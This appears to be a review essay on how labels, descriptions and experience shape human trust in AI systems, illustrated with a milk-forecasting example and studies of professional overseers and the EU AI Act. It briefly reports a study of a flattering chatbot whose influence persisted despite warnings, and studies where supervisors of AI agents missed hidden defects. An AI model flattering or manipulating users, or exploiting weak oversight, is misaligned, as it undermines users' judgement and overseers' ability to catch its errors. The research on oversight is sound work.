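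Oddly, trust didn't fall along with perceived competence, perhaps partly because different studies measured the two. People may also think a human is more competent than a partner needs to be. Ruth, for example, could rate the regional buyer above the program and still consider both good enough to forecast milk sales.

Some evidence suggests that contact itself makes a difference. In studies where people only imagined dealing with a partner, as in a vignette study, they rated machines much lower than humans for qualities such as empathy and rapport (g = −0.71). In studies with a real exchange, people rated the two about the same (g = 0.08). But only five studies used imagined encounters, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as which qualities they asked about. The gap is therefore not a reliable measure of how much prejudice a conversation removes.

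### What people learn from mistakes

Dietvorst and colleagues found that people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. They had participants forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do. Before the main task, they randomly assigned participants to watch a statistical model make forecasts and see how those turned out, to make forecasts themselves, to do both, or to do neither. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or on a human's.

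Participants who hadn't seen the model's forecasts were more willing to choose it than those who had. A favourable first impression therefore affected behaviour, but it didn't last once people saw the model's mistakes. Because the model was the better forecaster, this experience made people's trust in it less well calibrated.

Experience doesn't always have this effect. In two driving-simulator experiments, with 31 and 47 participants, people repeatedly rated their trust in an automated car during a drive on a motorway. Trust rose gradually as long as the car worked. For some participants the automation then failed, and the car slowed down and stopped safely at the side of the road. In the second experiment, half of the drivers had learned beforehand that reflections, for example from the side of a white lorry, could confuse the sensors, and had practised what would happen. These are the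 average trust ratings of the drivers who experienced the failure, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Group | Before the failure | Just after it | After the next overtaking manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment, no explanation beforehand | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment, explanation beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell after the failure but recovered almost at once. It hardly fell among drivers who had been told what might go wrong. This explanation didn't significantly lower trust at the start of the drive, so suppliers may have less to lose from admitting faults than they fear. Drivers in the first experiment had also experienced a failure during practice, but they were given no reason for it, and their trust still dropped. This suggests that the explanation mattered more than the practice failure.

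The result is tentative because the groups that experienced a failure in the second experiment had only 11 and 12 people, and the analysis tested each group's drop in trust separately, not the difference between them. By the end of the drive, the two groups' ratings were almost the same (5.96 without the explanation and 5.90 with it). If the advance information did protect trust, it did so only temporarily, by changing how drivers interpreted one event. The information also described how the system performs, so it was not a surface identity cue.

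The drivers may have forgiven the car because its failure was harmless and didn't recur. When a simulated car stops at the roadside, its driver loses only a minute. Participants in the forecasting experiments saw repeated errors, because even a good forecaster can't predict people's careers exactly. In the first experiment, drivers' trust also didn't recover after the car handed back control a second time, although the experiment ended too soon to show whether it would have. A machine that makes frequent small errors may therefore lose more trust than one that makes a single dramatic error, but no experiment here compares the two directly.

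### How quickly beliefs change

Researchers need to measure expectations after every result to find out how much of a first impression remains after a given amount of experience. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) did this with 240 people in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. Participants used a simulated AI assistant to check grammar, plan trips and answer questions about pictures, with ten rounds of each in random order. The assistant was right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures. In each round, participants decided whether to let the AI answer for them, saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the AI was to be right next time.

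Their estimates moved in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have. The standard for comparison was again Bayes' rule, in a version that treats a person's initial belief as if it came from a number of earlier observations. Suppose Ruth starts with a 50 per cent expectation of a good milk forecast and Owen with 90 per cent, and each holds that belief as firmly as if they had already watched the program for ten weeks. Over the next ten weeks, it makes eight good forecasts. By Bayes' rule, their expectations should become:

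Ruth: (0.5 × 10 + 8) / (10 + 10) = 0.65

Owen: (0.9 × 10 + 8) / (10 + 10) = 0.85

The gap between Ruth and Owen would shrink from 40 percentage points to 20 if they changed their minds as much as they should. If they change their minds only half as much, Ruth ends at 57.5 per cent and Owen at 87.5, a gap of 30 points. In that case, first impressions fade, but slowly enough to affect ten weeks of orders.

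People may have learned somewhat faster than Biswas and colleagues estimated. To gauge how firmly people held their beliefs, the researchers asked them what they would think if the AI's next answer turned out to be right and what they would think if it turned out to be wrong. Most people have little practice with such questions. Random errors in their answers would make the researchers' prediction less precise, which tends to make people look less responsive than they are. The strictest version of the analysis could use only about half of the rounds because many of these answers were inconsistent.

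The experiment also links initial trust with reliance. Before seeing any results, people expected more of the AI by 8.43 percentage points for each additional point on a five-point scale of trust propensity. An expectation 20 percentage points higher went with roughly 40 per cent higher odds of letting the AI answer. The experiment did not assign these expectations at random, so other differences between people may explain part of the link, but it held when the researchers allowed for the kind of task and how well the AI had just done.

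Participants also carried their expectations from one task to the next. Those whose expectations were 10 points higher at the end of the first task began the next about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues consider this irrational because the AI's accuracy in one task was unrelated to its accuracy in the others. But participants couldn't know that, and a person who has seen a program fail at grammar has some reason to doubt its travel plans. Whether or not this is rational, experience with one task becomes part of the first impression in another.

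### When manner replaces identity

Experience with an AI system also includes things that are only weak evidence of how well it performs. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put 786 people into small teams that worked on a task by text chat. Participants didn't know that some of their teammates were AI agents. The researchers had set some of these agents to be supportive and others to be contrarian. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in each teammate from 1 to 7 and guessed whether the teammate was human.

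Participants could not reliably tell AI teammates from human ones. They identified 32 per cent of the AI teammates as AI, but also took 28 per cent of the humans for AI. They trusted supportive agents more than contrarian ones, at 5.57 against 4.87, almost half a standard deviation. The gap between humans and AI agents was much smaller, at 5.47 against 5.22. Even this gap may have come from the agents' manner, because about half of them were meant to disagree with people, and the supportive ones scored slightly higher than the average human.

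Nobody knew who was an AI, so the study didn't test the effect of a label and can't show whether a supportive manner would outweigh an honest disclosure. It does show how quickly conduct can shape trust when people have no label to go on. Yan and colleagues interpret the difference as people using conversational cues to adjust their trust, but an agreeable teammate can be wrong, and one who points out a mistake may deserve more trust than one who praises it. People who stop relying on a system's name may start relying on its manner instead, which wouldn't necessarily improve their calibration.

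### How a first impression can protect itself

In all the experiments on learning, participants saw what the system did. Biswas and colleagues showed people the AI's answer even in rounds where they had chosen to answer themselves. At work, someone who distrusts a program may never open it, and so never see evidence that could change their mind.

Suppose Ruth thinks her own forecasts are right in 60 per cent of weeks, and she will look at the program's forecasts only while she expects them to be right more often. If she starts by expecting the program to be right in 50 per cent of weeks, she will never look, even though it is right in 80 per cent.

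Now suppose that a better note from the supplier raises her starting expectation to 65 per cent, which she again holds as firmly as if she had seen ten weeks of results. She tries the program. In one case out of five, its first forecast will be bad, and her expectation becomes:

(0.65 × 10 + 0) / (10 + 1) = 0.59

This is just below 60 per cent, so she gives up after one week, and again she never finds out how good the program is. If she had started at 75 per cent, the same bad week would have left her at 68 per cent, and she would have carried on. A difference in initial trust that would have faded with experience can therefore last if it affects whether someone keeps using the program.

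A good first impression can also last because it makes people less likely to look for mistakes. Owen's weekly use of the program gives him plenty of evidence, but he may not see all of its errors. If it forecasts too much milk, he has to pour some away. If it forecasts 100 crates when he could have sold 140, the shelf is empty by the afternoon and he may think the forecast was exactly right. To notice the mistake, he would have to count the customers who left without milk, and he has little reason to do that if he trusts the program. If the program summarised a long contract instead, neither kind of error would produce visible waste. He would find a missing clause only by reading the contract, which is the work he hoped to avoid.

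People can also change how a system behaves by treating it according to their first impression. The chatbot users who thought the chatbot was manipulative had more negative conversations with it, and customers who knew that a caller was a bot were curt and gave it less time to persuade them. People's distrust then seems to produce experiences that confirm it, even though they are using the system.

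This argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it. In the flattery experiment, the warnings made people slightly less inclined to use the chatbot again, but Ibrahim and colleagues measured only what people said they would do. The argument also depends on how easily people can avoid the system. If head office prints the forecast on every order form, Ruth will see it whether or not she trusts it, and she can hardly avoid comparing it with her sales. A colleague may tell her how well it works in his shop. She may also try it again when the supplier releases a new version, or when she has time to spare.

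### An experiment that could settle it

An experiment lasting several months could distinguish between these possibilities. A grocery chain would randomly give its managers either a flattering or an unflattering description of the same program for forecasting milk sales. It would also randomly decide whether each manager sees the forecast every week or has to open the program to get it. Managers would state their expectations before the first forecast and after each week's sales. The researchers would record the orders, how often managers opened the program, and how often they checked its forecast against past sales. They would also need to record when each shop ran out of milk, because sales would then understate demand and could hide errors in the forecast.

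If experience corrects first impressions, managers given either description should be placing the same orders after some weeks, however they get the forecast. If distrust lasts because managers avoid the program, the difference should persist only among those who have to open it. If the description affects how managers interpret what they see, the difference should persist even among those who see every forecast. Half of the shops could use an older, less accurate version of the program to test whether a flattering description stops managers from noticing that it is poor.

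The experiment would need about 800 managers in each of its four groups, or 3,200 in total, to have an 80 per cent chance of finding that a difference of 0.2 standard deviations lasts in one arrangement but disappears in the other. Varying the program's quality as well would require more. If the descriptions were different enough to move trust by half a standard deviation, about 130 managers in each group would be enough. Managers who share a delivery lorry will talk about the program, so the chain would also have to assign the same description to whole districts, which raises the numbers further.

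## Whether people who oversee AI systems respond to the same cues

When Ruth orders milk for one shop, she can decide how closely to look at the forecast. If head office promotes her to oversee the program, approving or correcting its orders for every shop in the chain, looking closely becomes her job. Most participants in the experiments on labels, faces and descriptions were students or online volunteers with no such duty, who judged a system for a few minutes and lost little or nothing if they were wrong.

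Ruth knows the milk trade, answers for mistakes, sees the program's work every day, has little time for each order, and has a duty to check. Some of these differences should weaken a label's effect on her trust, and others could strengthen it.

### Expertise

Someone who can judge a forecast has less need to consider its source, so expertise should weaken a label's effect. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) tested this most directly. The study showed eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read such images but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short case description and a suggested diagnosis. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some participants read that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. The advice was right in six cases and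 wrong in two. Participants rated its quality and then made their own diagnosis.

| | Radiologists | Internal and emergency physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in quality rating with the AI label | 0.53 | 0.22 (not significant) |
| Drop in quality rating when the advice was wrong | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right diagnosis in both cases with wrong advice | 28% | 17% |
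| Average accuracy with wrong advice | 50% | 38% |

(The last row follows from the two above it, because everyone who was neither wrong twice nor right twice must have got one of the two cases right.)

Despite their expertise, the radiologists were the only group to rate the advice significantly lower when they thought an AI had produced it. They were also better at noticing bad advice, and they lowered their ratings about twice as much when the advice was wrong as when it was labeled as coming from an AI.

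The label made no significant difference to either group's diagnoses. The experiment can't rule out a modest effect, especially among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.081), but wrong advice affected accuracy far more than the label did. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect decisions, or that the ratings did not reflect what the radiologists thought. Nobody diagnosed the X-rays without advice, so the experiment can't show how many of the errors the physicians would have made anyway.

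### Responsibility for errors

If a shop runs out of milk, Ruth has to explain why. This could make her examine each order more carefully, so that the label influences her less. But it could also make her prefer whichever source is easier to defend afterwards. Head office may accept "the buyer advised it" more readily than "the program advised it", even if the program is more often right.

In an experiment reported in *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), auditors received evidence that contradicted an estimate by a company's management. The evidence came from either their own firm's AI system or a human specialist. Auditors proposed smaller corrections to the estimate when the evidence came from the AI. This was particularly true when management had based the estimate on relatively objective inputs, which is surprising if people trust machines most with objective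 data.

Here the label changed the auditors' professional judgement as well as their opinion of the source. However, they were overseeing the company, not the AI. Their distrust of the AI made them less strict with management, because they discounted the AI and accepted more of management's figure.

The auditing experiment doesn't show that responsibility caused the distrust, because it had no comparison group of auditors without responsibility. *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla) varied the kind of decision. A high but imperfect accuracy rate increased people's reliance on an algorithm less than their reliance on a human adviser, and the difference was greater for decisions about financial reporting than for decisions about running the business. Outsiders are more likely to question a company's reported figures than its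 choice of supplier, so the result fits the idea that people are less forgiving of an algorithm's errors when they may have to justify relying on it.

But professionals don't always act on a description of the system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Germany and Italy. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan, and earned more if the chosen applicant did well. One group had no AI. Another had a "fair" AI and read that relying on it would keep them from discriminating by gender or nationality. A third had a "generic" AI and read that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

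The professionals in the study were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, despite an explicit warning about discrimination, and the generic AI's advice shifted their choices against women. They often ignored both AIs, although most would have earned more by always following the advice. The two AIs also made different recommendations, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of how they were described.

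In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. Responsibility may therefore make overseers careful mainly about the errors their employer cares about. For example, Ruth answers to head office, which will notice wasted milk sooner than it notices a customer who left without any.

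### Repeated exposure

After a few thousand orders, Ruth's trust should depend more on the program's record than on its name. The best evidence on how professionals' trust changes comes from Kim, Marshall and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust*. Thirty licensed American pharmacists checked whether the pills in a bottle matched a reference picture, while an AI recommended accepting or rejecting each bottle. Half also saw a chart of how certain the AI was.

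Before they started, the pharmacists' trust propensity averaged 72 out of 100. Three groups of young adults in an earlier study had scored between 69 and 73, so the pharmacists were not unusually trusting or distrustful of machines. They then worked through 100 bottles with the AI aid, which judged 82 of them correctly. After each bottle, they learned whether it had been filled correctly and rated their trust in the aid.

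An error lowered trust more than a correct recommendation raised it. Trust also fell further when the AI approved the wrong drug, which could harm a patient, than when it rejected the right one, which means the pharmacist has to check again. But the AI approved the wrong drug only twice, and the difference was significant only among pharmacists who saw the chart.

Kim and colleagues call the stronger reaction to errors a "negativity bias", but like Owen's loss of trust after one bad week, it can be reasonable. If a pharmacist expects the AI to be right 82 per cent of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had watched it check ten bottles, then under Bayes' rule one success should raise her expectation by less than 2 percentage points and one error should lower it by more than 7.

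Other reactions are harder to justify. When the AI correctly rejected a wrong drug, trust rose among pharmacists without the chart but fell among those with it, apparently because the chart often showed that the AI was unsure. Even so, the pharmacists with the chart trusted the AI more at the end than those without it, although this difference was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.04).

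Most overseers learn much less from experience than these pharmacists did, because nobody tells them after each decision whether it was right. Ruth finds out about some bad orders when a shop complains, and never hears about others. The pharmacists also all used the same AI under the same name, so the study can't show how long a label's effect would last.

### Working with AI every day

Overseers may also get used to AI in general, and the evidence on labels is better here. Programmers routinely review each other's code before it goes into use, and some review tools now show whether the author used AI. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly varied whether the author had supposedly used AI and whether the author was junior or senior.

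The AI label had no detectable effect on how engineers rated the code or its author. The estimated effect on the author's perceived competence was d = −0.07, with a confidence interval that included zero. Engineers did rate both the code and the author's competence higher when the author was labeled senior. Their years of reviewing code had not made them immune to surface cues in general, though they seemed immune to the AI label. Neither the AI label nor the rank label changed how many comments they left, which was the experiment's closest measure of how thoroughly they checked the code.

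Butler and colleagues think the AI label had no effect because the engineers were so familiar with AI, which nearly 98 per cent of them used to write code. Gai and colleagues had found that reviewers at a large Chinese technology company rated engineers who used AI as less competent (d = −0.31). The penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves (−0.46) and was close to zero among those who had (−0.02).

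Familiarity is a plausible explanation, but people who take up AI early probably liked it better to begin with. In 13 experiments on work from analytics to creative writing, Schilke and Reimann found that people trusted others less when they disclosed using AI. This loss of trust was smaller, but still present, among people who were favourable to technology. Some of the Microsoft engineers may also have missed the label, which was part of a short message above the code. At least some noticed it, since the engineers mentioned AI in 12 per cent of their feedback on code with the AI label, compared with 3 per cent for the rest.

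People who are familiar with AI may even prefer its judgments to a person's. An article by the Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers responded to an auditor's valuation. Among managers whose companies used AI, those who thought the figure came from an AI system moved nearly 20 per cent closer to it than those who thought it came from a person. However, the managers were being audited, so their reasons for accepting an AI system's figure may have differed from an overseer's.

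The Microsoft result may not extend to AI agents that write code by themselves, because the label described a person who had used a tool, and that person was still responsible for the code. The meta-analysis by Zehnle and colleagues found more resistance to AI that acts largely by itself. Huang and colleagues, in a study that predates language models, also found that engineers rejected code repairs more often when they thought a machine had made them without human help.

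A survey can't settle whether labels affect reviewers, because it records what reviewers believe they do. In eye-tracking research that Butler and colleagues cite, every programmer looked at the author's profile picture, but only 2 per cent reported doing so. The same limitation applies to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which uses a survey to compare how reviewers approach code by people and code by AI, including how authorship shapes their initial trust.

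### Limited time

Ruth has half a minute for each order, which is too short to go through a shop's sales history but long enough to read a label. Time pressure should therefore make the label matter more. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors Heuristic Responses to Human and Non Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) similarly predict that auditors will favour human specialists over machines more strongly when they think less deeply about the evidence, for instance because the explanation they receive is vague.

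There is little direct evidence about time limits. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians 21 short cases, each with an AI's recommendation. The AI was wrong in 11 of them. Half of the participants had no time limit and accepted 49 per cent of the wrong recommendations, while the others had 45 seconds per case and accepted 51 per cent.

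Time seems to have made no difference, but the two groups also saw different cases, and 45 seconds may be enough for a short one. The experiment shows that clinicians accept a lot of bad advice, but since everyone knew that the recommendations came from an AI, it does not show whether that was why they accepted them. The researchers recruited participants through a paid online panel and did not verify their qualifications.

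As with the radiologists, participants' trust did not match their behaviour. Before they learned which recommendations were wrong, they trusted those less than the correct ones, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations, counting cases where time ran out as rejections.

### Trust before the first output

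None of these studies measured how much overseers trusted a particular AI system before it had produced anything. The physicians and auditors saw a label together with advice, and the engineers saw a label beside finished code. Their responses therefore show how a label affects professionals' judgment of work they can already examine. A label might matter more when there is nothing to examine, for example when Ruth decides before her first week how many orders to check.

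Choudhury and colleagues came closest to measuring this. Before the first case, they asked participants how much they trusted AI recommendations in general. The answers did not clearly predict trust in the specific recommendations that followed, but a stated wish to use AI in clinical practice did. General trust and the wish to use AI are hard to separate, because the measure of general trust included a question about how likely participants were to act on an AI's recommendation. The statistical analysis may therefore have attributed their shared effect to the wish to use AI alone.

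The pharmacists' trust propensity also describes their view of machines in general, not of the pill checker. *Can I Get a Second Opinion?* (Hass, 2019) found that personal traits predicted how much people said they trusted automation in a medical screening task but did not significantly predict how much they used it. The military cadets in Pak and colleagues' study judged devices they had never used, but they were reading stories about other people and were not responsible for the outcome.

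A simple experiment could test this. Before a hospital or software company introduced a system, researchers would randomly vary one line in the announcement and ask the staff who would oversee the system what error rate they expected and how many outputs they planned to check. The researchers would then count how many outputs the staff checked.

### The duty to check

A rule that Ruth must check orders should weaken the label's effect on her, because she has to look even when she feels confident, but she can still miss errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little help. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Some misread the evidence they had. The participants were about equally confident in every task, although they found far more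 of the defects in some tasks than in others.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that spelled out what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The interface helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Neither study varied a label, but they show that an overseer's confidence and visible effort can be poor guides to how many faults she catches.

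Researchers who study oversight in workplaces consider the evidence limited. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments use artificial checking tasks and that much of the other writing on oversight is conceptual. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey on reviewing AI-generated code, calls for controlled and field studies of reviewers' automation bias and fatigue.

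### How a cue changes the number of faults caught

An invented example shows what a label could do to an overseer's results. Ruth's program places 1,000 orders a week, and 50 of them are faulty. She picks orders to check at random, and when she checks a faulty one, she notices the fault 80 per cent of the time. On average, she will catch:

checking 400 orders: 50 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 16 faults

checking 200 orders: 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8 faults

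If a flattering name or a friendly face leads the overseer to check 200 orders instead of 400, she catches 8 faults instead of 16, and 42 reach the dairy instead of 34. If an unflattering name leads her to check 800, she catches 32. But at three minutes per order, that takes her whole 40-hour week instead of 20 hours.

Whether that time is well spent depends on how often the program gets orders wrong. With 50 faults in 1,000 orders, Ruth has to check 25 orders for each fault she catches, which takes 75 minutes. If her time costs £20 an hour and a fault costs the chain £60, she spends £25 to save £60, so the distrustful Ruth does better. If the supplier improves the program so that only 5 orders in 1,000 are faulty, each fault she catches takes 250 checks and costs £250, and she would do better to check less. A label that makes Ruth more trusting therefore does harm with the first version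 of the program but saves money with the second, and she can't tell from the label which version she has.

A cue can also affect how carefully she checks. If she still opens 400 orders but skims them and notices only 40 per cent of the faults, she catches 8, the same number as if she had checked half as many orders. Her timesheet may look much the same, and head office would not see the problem.

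She would do better still by choosing which orders to check. If the 200 strangest-looking orders contain 30 of the 50 faults, she would catch 24 by checking only those, more than she would find in 400 random ones. A label could help her choose only if it differs between outputs, such as a note that a particular code change came from an AI, and if the outputs with that note contain more faults.

### What European law requires

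Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to the systems covered by Annex I.

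Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. The auditors may have relied too little on their AI system when they discounted its evidence. An overseer who properly understands a system's capacities should be less prone to either error, but awareness of a bias may not be enough to prevent it. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who read a warning about a flattering chatbot trusted it less, but the warning did not detectably reduce the chatbot's influence on them.

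Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. A provider can explain the bias in a manual, but the overseer's employer usually decides how many outputs she must approve in an hour and what happens if she falls behind.

Article 14 requires oversight to match the system's risks, but it sets no general minimum for how many outputs someone must check. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, it is stricter. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. Ruth's program would probably not count as high-risk, but the arithmetic is the same for one that does. Even if she knows all about automation bias, she will miss 42 of the 50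 faults if she has time for only 200 random checks.
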